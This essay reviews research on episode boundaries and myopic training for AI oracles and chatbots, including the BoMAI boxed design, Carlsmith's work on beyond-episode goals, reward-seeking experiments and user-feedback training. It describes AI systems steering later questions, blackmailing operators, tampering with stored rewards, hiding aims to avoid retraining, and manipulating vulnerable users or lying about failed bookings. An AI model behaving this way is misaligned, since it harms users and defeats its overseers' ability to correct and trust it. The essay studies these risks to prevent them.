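Reinforcing a bridge is a good result, but a bad result can earn the same score. Suppose a report of 5% led the official to give up on the road and ask what the bridge's stone would sell for, and the ministry then tore the bridge down. If this left the road with a 5% chance of being open, the January report's expected score would again be 0.9525.

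The length of the scoring window therefore matters, as does the number of scores that developers add together. Lowering the discount factor cannot help here, because the January answer already gets credit for only one score. A long window is harmless if the answer can't influence the outcome, as with a forecast of rain. Otherwise, each extra day or question in the window gives the answer more opportunity to influence the outcome.

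### Settling one reward before asking again

Armstrong and O'Rourke have a rule that would prevent this. If people use several low-bandwidth oracles, they should settle each oracle's answer and reward before moving on to the next question. The rule is meant to stop two oracles from each sending half of a dangerous message, but the road example shows that it is useful even without collusion. Suppose the ministry used a different oracle in February, one that had no information about the January forecast and answered every question honestly. Its answer about the bridge would still raise the first oracle's score.

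If the ministry followed the rule, it would have to stop asking questions for 80 days to get one forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend breaking large questions into parts that people can check separately, but no part of a forecast about March reveals the state of the road in January.

The rule still allows self-fulfilling predictions. In one example, an oracle names the company whose shares will do best over the next week, and investors could make the prediction come true by buying the shares.

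Hiding the answer prevents these as well as steering. Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. If people are going to read an answer, the oracle gets zero and shuts down before they do, so the next question can follow at once. In an "erasure", a machine hides the answer for later scoring. The window then stays open until the outcome is known, and until then nobody may put the same question to another oracle. If the official asked another oracle in February, the hidden January answer would have to predict a world in which people had read the February answer.

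Rubi and Johannes doubt that people would keep to this. Operators want answers, so they are likely to repeat a question, perhaps in different words. Answers to related questions can also reveal part of what the erasure was supposed to hide. For example, the official can learn something about the road from an answer about the bridge.

Developers could also end the episode after a short, fixed time, whether or not every outcome is known. Rubi and Johannes find a problem with each way of treating forecasts that are still open. If the reward includes how well those forecasts are likely to do, the system can gain immediately by making their outcomes look more certain. If the reward includes only forecasts that have been settled, a January forecast about March gets no reward, so the system has no reason to make it accurate. Developers might link short forecasts into a longer one, for example by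 having the system predict each week what it will forecast the next week. But this would score the system against its own later forecasts. Rubi and Johannes are not optimistic about using short time steps to make predictions safe.

### Locking the answer in a room

Developers can also keep an answer in a sealed room until somebody has scored it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses this idea in a theoretical design called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. Each episode has a fixed number of steps and runs as follows:

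1. An operator enters a room containing the computer and starts the episode, which locks the door. No information can leave the room while the door is closed.
2. At each step, BoMAI prints a text of limited length on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
3. To leave, the operator presses a button. If any steps remain, the computer first fills them in with blank replies and rewards of 0, and only then does the door open.
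4. The operator leaves and can act on what BoMAI wrote. The next episode begins when an operator returns and starts it.

A time limit ensures that every episode ends. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the total reward for the current episode and gives no weight to reward from later episodes.

In the causal diagram of this design, an action can affect the room, and the room can affect the outside world once the door opens. The outside world can then affect the room in the next episode, and through it the next episode's rewards. But those rewards do not count towards the earlier action, and the rewards that do count are final by the time the door opens. Since no path runs from an action through the outside world to a reward that counts, BoMAI has no control incentive on the outside world. Cohen and colleagues conclude that BoMAI would have no use for power outside the room, even if it knew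 exactly how to get it.

The zeros also ensure that BoMAI cannot gain by driving the operator out early, since 0 is the lowest possible reward. But the room does not prevent BoMAI from using one answer to steer later questions in the same episode, because it maximises the episode's total reward. A ministry that wanted per-question scoring would have to end the episode after every answer by opening the door.

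The operator also has to score each answer before its consequences are known. A forecast about the road would get its reward on 10 January, based on how good it sounded. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell correct answers from convincing ones. They consider this a safe failure, because people can discover outside the room that an answer was bad and try again.

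"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" treats blackmail as a more serious concern. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. But it can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. This seems right for an open threat, but the operator also has to give up any useful answers from the episode.

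In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) sketch a way to build the room that they say a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by alternating layers of near-vacuum and concrete, and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in a vacuum layer rises, the computer's memory is erased and explosives destroy the whole structure.

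A variant of BoMAI can handle distant events. In this variant, the operator gives BoMAI no reward. Each episode ends with a description of a possible event, and the operator types how likely it seems. BoMAI uses a log of earlier events to predict how the event will turn out, and aims for the operator's probability to score well against that prediction. The road question could therefore count in January instead of March. To remove the incentive to influence events, the design makes BoMAI predict the log as if its own answers could not change it.

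### A reward that sits in memory

Opening the door may not make the rewards final, because the computer still stores them and, as Cohen and colleagues note, its memory can be changed. BoMAI might trick the operator into starting a process outside that eventually changes the memory cell holding its reward. If BoMAI believed that the stored number was its real reward, events after the door opened could still affect that reward for as long as somebody could change the number.

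Whether BoMAI would believe this depends on how it learns. It considers a huge collection of world-models, each of which predicts the replies and rewards that will follow BoMAI's actions. It gives each world-model a prior probability and updates these probabilities after every step. At the start of an episode, it picks the most probable world-model and plans with it. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and these episodes become rarer as BoMAI has less to learn.

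One world-model treats the reward as the number the operator types, and another treats it as the number the computer ends up storing. Both predict the same rewards as long as nobody has altered the memory, so the system cannot tell them apart from experience. But a system that plans with the stored-number model could have an incentive to influence the outside world. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not by itself ensure that the system will behave as the diagram suggests, since the system may be planning with a different one.

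*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the same problem for reinforcement learning in general. A capable agent might notice that each of its past successes ended with a high value in a certain memory location. It would then have reason to deceive people and avoid being shut down so that it could change that value later.

The proposed remedy is a prior that favours world-models needing little memory during an episode. Each world-model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It has one work tape of limited length and another of unlimited length, but it can use the unlimited tape only between episodes. If the limited tape has ℓ cells, the prior is proportional to

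β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1. A world-model in which the reward is the typed number can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and update it afterwards. A world-model in which outside events change the reward has to keep track of those events during the episode, which should take extra cells. If it needs 20 more cells and β is one half, its prior is lower by a factor of about a million. A world-model could also store information in the machine's internal states instead of on the tape, so the 2021 version counts those as memory too.

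The main safety result, the eventual-benignity theorem, concerns what happens after many episodes. A world-model is benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode match some real quantity that does not depend on what BoMAI's actions in that episode cause outside. The theorem states that

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode on, every world-model BoMAI plans with is benign) = 1

So for any chance of failure that developers are willing to accept, a small enough β achieves it. The proof combines three claims:

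- With probability 1, the world-models BoMAI picks eventually become accurate to within any small error ε, given the actions it takes.
- If β is small enough, then with high probability BoMAI eventually stops picking world-models that need more memory than the true one.
- Any world-model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than the true one.

If all three hold, BoMAI cannot keep picking world-models that are not benign. The claim about accuracy requires the true world-model to be in BoMAI's collection, so the collection must be so large that nobody could run the design. Cohen and colleagues prove the claim about small β but only assume the last claim, which they call the Space Requirements Assumption.

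The assumption is plausible because describing a room and its surroundings should take more memory than describing the room alone. But it compares an approximate world-model with the true one, and the approximate model might simplify the room and use the saved memory for a crude picture of the outside. Cohen and colleagues make this harder by requiring ε to be small and measuring the error over the entire future, but they do not prove that these measures are enough.

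Their evidence is also thin. Cohen and colleagues took ten simulated environments from a public leaderboard. Among the agents that scored above the median in each, they found the one with the smallest neural network, measured by its widest layer. The widths generally increased with the number of variables describing the environment, from 20 units for a car with 2 variables to 400 for a walking robot with 24. A harder version of the robot task, also with 24 variables, needed 1,600 units, so difficulty also matters. These networks also learned to act, which is different from predicting an environment. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and propose testing whether a model needs more memory when its environment fully contains another environment.

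Even if the assumption is true, the theorem does not cover BoMAI's early episodes. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn quickly that rewards stop when the door opens, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This lesson helps against simple plans to earn more after the operator leaves, but it does not rule out the stored-number model, which predicts the same zero rewards until somebody alters the memory. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

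### Leaks between everyday sessions

Companies do not run their chatbots in sealed rooms, so one answer can influence later sessions through saved notes, shared files, learning from old conversations and users' memories. This influence breaks the boundary between episodes only if it lets an answer affect a score credited to that answer. BoMAI learns from every past episode and its operators remember earlier ones, yet its boundary holds.

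A system with saved memory might write a note on Monday and read it on Tuesday. If Monday's score is final and Tuesday's score does not count towards writing the note, the note only carries information. But if a score from January is still open in February, the system could leave itself a note in January to bring up the bridge, and following that note in February would raise the January score. Developers can also merge two sessions into a single episode when they train a system to take good notes. The obvious way to judge a note is by how well the system answers later with its help, but then the later score counts towards the earlier session.

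Several copies of a system may work from the same files at the same time. A file of background facts does no more than pass on information if every score it could influence is already final. That is unlikely with many copies running, because some will be answering while others wait for their scores. This overlap breaks Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule even if each copy has its own conversation. The clearest violation is a file that the scoring program reads. If the ministry records road closures in a spreadsheet that the system can edit, a session in February can change the January score even if nothing about the road has changed.

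Developers can train on old logs without extending the episode if they use the score each answer originally received and that score was final before the episode ended. If graders return in June and rescore January's answers in light of later events, the window for those answers grows to about five months. Labelling each answer in a conversation by how the whole conversation turned out also extends the episode, because later successes then count towards earlier answers. Even with the original scores, developers create an outer loop like the one in Krueger's experiments if they add up the scores for each version and keep the version with the highest total.

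People's memories are the hardest leak between episodes to close, and closing it would defeat the purpose of asking questions. Cohen and colleagues rely on these memories. In their example, operators discover that one of BoMAI's proposals was faulty, return with a better understanding of the problem, and ask for the best argument against the next proposal. BoMAI's earlier answer has changed the later question, but BoMAI gained nothing from this because the earlier rewards were already final.

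The same is true if Monday's flattery makes the official rate Tuesday's answer more generously, as long as Tuesday's rating doesn't count towards Monday's answer. The episodes are no longer separate if the official can revise Monday's rating on Friday, or gives one rating for the whole week, because what the official remembers from later days can then affect Monday's reward. The ministry could prevent this by collecting a separate rating for each answer before the official acts on it, and then locking that rating. The official would then have to rate the road forecast in January, before knowing whether it was right.

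## Whether a system's goals stop where the episode stops

Training only selects behaviour that scores well, and many goals can produce the same behaviour. So even if the ministry ensures that training gives the system no credit for changing later questions, the system could still learn the goal of getting good scores all year. It would then have a reason to influence those questions, however the developers add up the scores.

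### The designers' episode and the one training enforces

In *Two concepts of an "episode"* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of the word. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit of activity that designers choose to call an episode and reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivised episode is the period after an action over which training penalises a system for neglecting the consequences. It extends only as far as the consequences that affect how training adjusts the system. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivised episode can last at most six months, and it may be much shorter.

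The two differ in ordinary language models. A model that predicts text produces one token at a time, so a designer might call each token an episode. But in a transformer, the standard design for such models, later predictions can use the calculations made at earlier tokens, and training adjusts those calculations to reduce the later errors too. The incentivised episode is therefore longer than one token. Something similar happens if the ministry's developers train on Monday's and Tuesday's questions as a single transcript. To reduce Tuesday's error, training then adjusts some of the calculations the system made while reading Monday's question, even though nobody credited Tuesday's score to Monday's answer.

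Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. By this definition, one transcript contains two episodes if developers reward a system for some work and then separately for confessing any cheating. Several transcripts can also make up one episode if they earn a single reward together.

Carlsmith writes that, by definition, training does not directly push a system to care about anything after the incentivised episode. A reader objected that the definition specifies only which events create the pressure, not which goals that pressure produces. Developers could reward, within the episode, whatever behaviour best indicates concern for later events, which would push the system towards long-range goals even though no later event affected the reward. The objection seems right, and Carlsmith concedes that such cases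 make the concept hard to define precisely.

### Why short episodes might produce short-sighted goals

Carlsmith's *Two sources of beyond-episode goals* (2023) sets out the basic argument that training on short episodes gives a system no direct reason to acquire longer-term goals and penalises those goals whenever they reduce reward. His example is a system with five minutes to solve a maths problem. If its only goal is that somebody eventually solves the problem, it might spend the time writing a letter urging the world to solve it within a century. It would then score badly, and training would change it. Likewise, a forecaster that overstates the chance of rain by 0.3 on Monday to get an easy question on Tuesday loses 0.09 on Monday, and per-question training counts only that loss.

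Developers can add to this pressure by offering the system a bad trade. If they suspect that a system trained to collect gold coins wants coins over all time, they can let it give up coins now for more coins later, then train against that choice. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the system understands that it is in training. A system that understands its situation might refuse the trade to avoid being changed, which would leave developers with no behavior to train against.

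The pressure against steering is also weak when steering barely affects the score. Under the squared rule, reporting 0.62 instead of an honest 0.6 worsens the average score by 0.0004. Even if developers compared the two reports on the same outcomes, they would need about 2,400 forecasts before the average difference was as large as its standard error. Choosing between two equally accurate wordings doesn't change the score at all, so per-question training doesn't discourage a system from picking the wording that leads to easier questions.

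### How a goal can outlast the episode

Goals do not include a time limit by default. "Solve the problem I've been given" is a natural goal for the maths system to learn, and a system with that goal might keep pursuing it after the five minutes are up. "Collect coins" and "collect coins within ten minutes" earn the same reward if every test lasts ten minutes, but the first is simpler. If training favours the simpler of two goals that score equally well, it may produce the one without the limit.

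A system may also measure time differently than its designers do. Carlsmith points out that a model's natural units of time might be tokens, simulated steps or clicks. A system that has learned to finish within 100 clicks has not learned to ignore what happens next week, because 100 clicks could take a minute or a month.

A system could also come to plan beyond the episode by imitating people. Language models first learn from human writing, and people plan years ahead. If the official asks how an experienced grain minister would handle the shortage, the system may answer as that minister would, including steps that prepare for next winter. If it kept up the imitation, it would act on long-range plans that it had not learned from any reward.

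Carlsmith is wary of the view, held by some writers, that a system will start with a mix of habits and impulses, reflect on them, and settle on a long-range goal. He notes that reflective people often choose short-term goals, and that AI safety researchers who care about the very distant future may too readily expect AIs to care about it too.

Training might extend a goal beyond the episode because the longer-term version scores better. Suppose a system wants to satisfy its curiosity during the current episode, and this distracts it from its work. If it wanted to satisfy its curiosity for years, it might work hard now so that developers would leave its goals alone. Its scores would rise, so training could favour the change. But gradient descent makes small changes, each of which has to improve the score, and slightly extending the system's horizon may not make it work harder. Carlsmith compares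 this to slightly adjusting the synapses of someone who wants to spend time with their family in order to make them devoted to the distant future. He doubts that training would extend goals this way but does not rule it out.

### A judge who looks ahead

Developers can also build a long-range goal into a per-question reward by asking a judge to rate how useful each answer will prove. Suppose the official rates advice on 10 January by how much grain it seems likely to save by spring. The rating is final that day, and no later rating counts. Although the episode lasts only a few minutes, a system can earn high ratings by planning months ahead. It can work out what each answer would lead to by spring and choose the one whose results the official would like best.

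Critics of myopic training have a general argument for this. Let M(s, a) be the judge's rating of answer *a* in situation *s*, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Define a new reward:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the answers *a*′ available in the next situation. A system that maximises the discounted total of R values an answer at R plus γ times the best value available next. If those values equal M, this adds back the term that R subtracts, leaving M(s, a). The system therefore ranks answers exactly as a per-question system rewarded with M does. For example, suppose an answer is rated 8, the best answer in the next situation would be rated 9, and γ is 0.9. Then R is 8 − 8.1 = −0.1, and adding back the discounted future value of 8.1 gives 8.

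The same kinds of thinking can therefore earn a high score under either scheme. If planning helps a system find answers with a high total R, it also helps the system find answers with a high M.

Predicting what the system will write later can also expose the judge to manipulation. Suppose a system writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the judge rates each paragraph by predicting the rest of the book. If the predicted book contains propaganda that sways the judge, the first paragraph gets a higher rating, and training reinforces the plan to manipulate. A judge who predicts the book only vaguely may avoid being swayed, but cannot properly reward good plans that depend on details.

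Judges' estimates are also noisier than outcomes. As Carlsmith notes, a judge may be able to tell whether a plan will make a company successful in three years but not whether it will also harm other people. Training on such ratings makes it harder to know which long-term goal the system has learned.

The equivalence between M and R assumes that the system cannot interfere with the scoring. If it can, a system rewarded for the total has reason to seek out situations where it could raise its scores, while a system rewarded per question gains only from interference that raises its score on the current question. The argument also has little force for questions with checkable answers. When a program scores a rain forecast by checking whether it rained, the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how useful the forecast will be. The argument is much stronger for an oracle that gives advice.

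### Reward in this episode or in all of them

Some systems may come to pursue reward for its own sake. Whether such a system tries to influence later questions depends on which rewards it pursues. An on-episode reward seeker pursues only the reward that reinforces its current action, so it gains nothing on Monday from making Tuesday's question easier. A beyond-episode reward seeker does gain from this, because it also pursues reward outside the current episode, such as reward given to any copy that runs on the same parameters.

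A system could think of itself from the start as all the copies of its model, not just the one running in the current episode. The text that models first learn from tends to refer to an AI by its model name, as though all the copies were one thing, and developers often train every copy to have the same character. One model, when asked to write instructions for a cheating detector, reasoned about how to weaken them, although nobody was going to use the detector in that episode. This is slight evidence that the model cared about what happened beyond the episode, but researchers had trained it to cheat, so ordinary systems may well behave differently.

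Training penalises beyond-episode aims when episodes interact. If the system that earns a separate reward for confessing its cheating has such aims, it might conceal a cheat so that developers don't block it in future, and so score worse on the confession. When several copies work on shared code and each earns a reward for its own part, a copy that does its own part less well in order to help the others also scores worse.

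A system may also try to change which tasks come later, influence the program that scores them, or leave clues for later copies. These attempts take effort, and a monitor may sometimes catch and punish them, so they lower the average score on the current episode even if they raise later scores. Per-question training should therefore work against question steering, provided that the system tries it during training and it lowers the current score.

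If the episodes are isolated, a system whose goals extend beyond the episode cannot make these mistakes. The oracle that Rubi and Johannes imagined, trained only on historical data, is in this position. Training might not change its preference for easier questions until a real official began reading its answers.

Even a penalty may not remove the goal of seeking reward beyond the episode. The system might learn to hold back during training so that developers leave the goal alone, which researchers call goal-guarding. Training might turn it into an on-episode reward seeker before it learns to do this, since the two are so similar that a small change in the system's idea of itself could be enough. A beyond-episode seeker also keeps meeting easy chances to help other copies, and it loses reward each time it takes one. But a reward seeker already pays close attention to how developers judge it,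 which is much of what it needs to know to hide its aims. Developers who discard systems that fail safety tests would then tend to keep the ones that hide their aims well.

One tentative estimate from 2026, based on these considerations, covers reward seekers in the near future. It gives a 55% chance to on-episode seekers, 25% to beyond-episode seekers that guard their goals, and 20% to beyond-episode seekers that don't. These numbers are judgements. They apply only if the system pursues reward in the first place, so they do not mean that 45% of oracles would steer.

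Redwood Research describes two complications. An on-episode seeker might treat its whole period of service as one long episode, which would give it the same reason to steer later questions as a beyond-episode seeker. A system might also want to stay in use, even if that means getting less reward. An oracle with that aim could favour answers that keep the official coming back.

### What experiments have measured

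The closest experiment, reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tests whether models pursue reward, but not how far ahead they pursue it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at improving its abilities, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the program that scores answers, rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise.

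A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On several coding and alignment tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. But Højmark and colleagues say their definition of reward seeking covers both models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it as a means to something else.

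A follow-up, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), suggests separating these by changing what a model believes about whether its graders have power over its long-term goals, then checking whether its behaviour changes. The researchers think current models mostly want approval for its own sake. Even if that is right, a model could want approval for itself in this episode or for all its copies in every episode. A more direct test for an oracle would teach one copy that a certain answer leads to easier questions later and another copy that it does not, while keeping the present reward the same. No published experiment appears to have done this.

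*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which the model's behaviour is hard to interpret. A prompt asks o3 for one kind of number, while a hint indicates that another kind earns the reward. The late version of o3 sometimes followed the hint even after reading that a human would review its reasoning if it did. People who saw this reasoning often thought the model sought reward only within the current episode, but one of the experimenters wrote that "we can't tell what it is". A commenter disagreed, arguing that a system with long-range plans would avoid exposing itself so carelessly. The experimenter replied that such a system might have learned to seek reward out of habit, and might reason correctly that getting caught in a toy test would not lead developers to retrain it. However, the experimenter doubted that this model could coherently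 pursue a secret long-term goal.

Redwood Research discusses a more revealing experiment called an honest test. Developers truthfully offer a system control of its own reward inside a sealed container. An on-episode seeker should take the maximum reward immediately, while a system that cares about its future might refuse in order to stay in use. But the system has to believe the offer, because a suspicious on-episode seeker might refuse too.

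### What remains for an oracle

Whether a forecasting design works can depend on the scope of the system's goals. Arun, in *Recursive forecasting* (2026), considers a forecaster that cares only about rewards it will receive soon. If its developers grade three-month forecasts immediately, it may write impressive reasoning instead of making accurate forecasts. Arun proposes linking monthly forecasts into a chain, each predicting the next, and checking only the last against the outcome. This relies on the forecaster making each forecast solely to earn that forecast's score. Arun says the forecaster might collude with its later copies to make reward easier to get, but is unsure how serious this risk is.

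Suppose forecasts are scored with the squared rule, the January forecast for the mountain road is 0.6, and February's news will move the true probability to either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal chances. A February forecaster that optimizes only its own score reports 0.9 or 0.3. One that also optimizes January's score reports halfway between the January forecast and the true probability, at 0.75 or 0.45. This reduces the expected loss over both forecasts from 0.24 to 0.195. The developers use the same per-question rewards in both cases, but the second forecaster's report to the official reflects only half the change in probability. Training on February's score would discourage this shading, which raises the expected February loss by 0.0225, but a system that had learned to shade its forecasts elsewhere might do it here before training corrected it.

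Per-question reward removes one reason for steering later questions, but the system may have others. It might steer because it is imitating someone with long-range plans, because it has learned to care about distant results, or because it expects its copies to reason as it does and help it in return. A fixed list of rainfall questions protects against steering whatever the system's goals are, because it leaves the system nothing to steer.

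## Conversations trained on user feedback

In a conversation with a chatbot, the questions are not fixed in advance, because the user writes each new message after reading the last answer. An answer can make the user's next request easier to satisfy, or make the user more likely to send another message.

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, measured how often ChatGPT's replies set the direction of the conversation. They collected the chat histories of 300 people, about 825,000 turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. They had GPT-4o label whether each reply ended with a follow-up question or a request for information, and whether the user went along with it. Users followed ChatGPT's lead in 18.3% of turns and ignored it in 24.6%. The other 57.1% of turns had no such question or request, so users followed ChatGPT's lead about 43% of the time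 when it offered one. The share of conversations in which the user followed ChatGPT's lead at least once rose from about 11% to almost 50%, mostly after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024.

These figures are rough because GPT-4o's labels for this task matched human labels only 75% of the time, and because an ordinary request such as "Which city are you in?" counts as a suggestion. Longer conversations also give people more chances to follow a suggestion. If the chance were 18.3% at every turn, about 33% of two-turn conversations and 64% of five-turn conversations would include a followed suggestion. The study supports the first premise of the argument for steering, that answers affect later questions, but it does not show that training rewarded ChatGPT for this.

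### Dividing credit among the turns

Suppose an official asks the ministry's system for a delivery plan. The system asks where the grain is going, asks for the date, and then produces the right plan. A program scores these three replies 0, 0 and 1. Developers can turn these scores into credit for each reply in several ways. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9.

| Credit for each reply | First question | Second question | Plan |
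|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Its own reward plus discounted later rewards | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| One score for the conversation, given to every reply | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row is per-question scoring, and the other two are cumulative. Under cumulative scoring, the system can learn to ask useful questions because they get credit for the plan that follows. But a first reply would earn the same credit if it persuaded the official to accept a rough outline, which is easier to get right than a full plan.

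The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, describes training a model with one final reward for everything it writes during a long task. The model periodically summarises its work so that it can continue beyond the amount of text it can read at once. The reward also applies to these summaries, so training reinforces the ones that led to good results.

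In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of assigning credit. They trained models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters to talk with simulated users for up to 16 turns. The training tasks included booking travel, solving story puzzles and working out a hidden rule for a set of numbers. Training compared eight attempts at each task and made the replies from the better ones more likely.

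The researchers varied how they scored the whole conversation and how they divided credit among its turns. They scored a conversation by either the sum of its rewards or a discounted sum, which favours conversations that succeed early. They gave every turn equal credit, credited each turn with its own reward plus discounted later rewards ("reward-to-go"), or credited each turn with its own reward, rescaled so that a reply earning nothing still got half a point. The table gives average scores across eight test environments.

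| Score for the conversation | Credit for each turn | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Equal | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Discounted sum | Rescaled own reward | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Discounted sum | Reward-to-go | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Plain sum | Equal | 0.466 | 0.508 |

When credit was divided equally among turns, discounting later rewards improved the average by about 0.06 for both models. How credit was divided mattered less. The second and third rows rank in opposite order for the two models, so small differences here mean little.

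Qian and colleagues left out the simplest scheme, in which each turn gets only its own unscaled reward, because it quickly made training collapse. Most replies earned zero, including questions that narrowed down the right answer. The collapse is evidence against per-question scoring only when rewards are that sparse. An overseer could have given a useful question some credit as soon as the model asked it.

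In most of these environments, fixed rules determine whether the model has made progress on the task, so the model gains little by flattering the user. The exception is an environment where the task is to influence a simulated user. The model argues with the user and earns reward when the user's attitude changes.

### When the next message is the score

When developers train on user feedback, the user's next message can be both the next question and the grade for the last answer. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, use it this way to train customer-service agents on simulated users. If the user confirms something, wraps up or supplies information the agent asked for, the preceding reply gets +1. If the user asks for clarification, challenges the solution or changes their mind, it gets −1. A vague reaction counts as 0. The method compares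 these reactions, and the final success or failure of the task, with other attempts at the same task, then adds the two results:

credit = outcome advantage + 0.5 × reaction advantage

Compared with rewarding the outcome alone, this raised average success on nine tests from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion. The largest gains were on telecoms tasks. For the smaller model, that gain disappeared when the researchers randomised which reactions counted as good or bad.

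The reaction term depends only on the user's next message, but it still rewards influence over that message. An agent can avoid a challenge by giving a better answer or by making the user reluctant to object. As with the January road forecast, an answer can raise its own score by changing what comes next, so leaving out the scores of later answers does not remove the incentive. Zhao and colleagues cap the weight on reactions at 0.5 so that verified success counts for more overall. They expect this to reduce the risk of reward hacking (scoring well in ways the developers did not intend) but not eliminate it.

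Nie and colleagues used a similar signal to train Meta's social chatbots. They trained one model to predict whether a user would send another message within ten minutes of a reply, and another to predict a thumbs-up. They used both predictions to help choose which replies to train on, although annotators' preferences remained the main source of reward. A user may send another message because the reply was enjoyable, but also because it left a story unfinished.

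*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations went on more than twice as long on average after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. They also tended to last longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and people who are already attached to a chatbot may talk to it longer whatever it replies. Even so, a model trained on chat logs like these to predict whether the user will continue could learn to give messages of either kind high scores.

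### Training on simulated users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns when its reward comes from users who approve of harmful answers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. There were four kinds of conversation:

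- In therapy talk, the user describes a temptation such as gambling, drugs or violence, and the model replies once.
- In political questions, the user reveals an opinion while asking about a political issue, and the model replies once.
- In booking assistance, the user wants a ticket but the booking tool returns an error, which the user cannot see. These conversations have two turns.
- In action advice, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful and decides after the model's first reply. These also have two turns.

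The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10, and the reward for a conversation was its average rating. The researchers took the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. They trained the model to make the replies in the good examples more likely and those in the bad examples less likely, then repeated the process with new conversations. Every reply in a selected conversation got the same label, good or bad, which is a form of equal credit.

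At first, harmful answers could win over all the simulated users. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged users' harmful desires, agreed with extreme political views and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asks for approval to sell medicine taken from work. The trained model approves and gives advice on how to avoid detection.

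The researchers then made only some of the therapy users exploitable. Notes at the start of each conversation described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the rest appropriately.

Such a small group can be enough because the model can adjust its reply to the notes, so encouraging one user does not lower its ratings from the others. The selection rule may also have helped, because the top sixteenth (6.25%) of conversations can include every conversation with an exploitable user if those get the highest ratings. If the model could not tell users apart, a harmful reply that gained 4 points with an exploitable user and lost 2 points with anyone else would raise the average rating only if more than a third of users were exploitable.

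One of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour very little, even when these examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity. Developers relying on those tests could therefore have thought the model was safer than it was. Even without the safety examples, the scores often did not change after the harmful training, and they did not change at all when only 2% of users were exploitable.

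The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried four versions of this filter, which often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The filter was worse at detecting this subtler behaviour.

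Similar harmful behaviour appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the conversations so that harmful answers would often earn high ratings. The experiments show that models can learn to exploit such ratings even if they are rare, but did not measure how often real people give them.

### Which effects need a second turn

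Most of these effects do not depend on cumulative scoring. The therapy and political conversations had only one reply, so the model had no later rating to gain. A false booking confirmation also pleases the user immediately, before they can find out that it is false. Per-question scoring with the same ratings would probably produce all three effects.

Action advice is different because the simulated user may act between the first reply and the second. A user who takes the harmful step has a good experience and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Suppose a cautious first reply leads to ratings of 6 and 6, while an encouraging one leads to 5 and 9. The cautious reply gets the higher first rating, but the encouraging one leads to the higher average, 7 against 6. This is a form of question steering because the first answer changes the situation that the next message is about.

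The researchers wrote this delayed benefit into the simulation, and they acknowledge that it is unrealistic. The user's first rating may also have favoured encouragement. Training another model on the first rating alone would show how much of the behaviour came from the second rating.

A second turn can also help a model recognise which users to exploit. In follow-up therapy experiments, half the users were exploitable, and the researchers removed the notes about users' character. When the opening messages gave only faint clues, the model struggled to tell the two groups apart in one-turn conversations but did so easily in two-turn conversations. When the opening messages were identical, so that only later messages could distinguish the groups, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Its first reply may not have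 been written as a test, since an ordinary reply could have drawn out the same clues.

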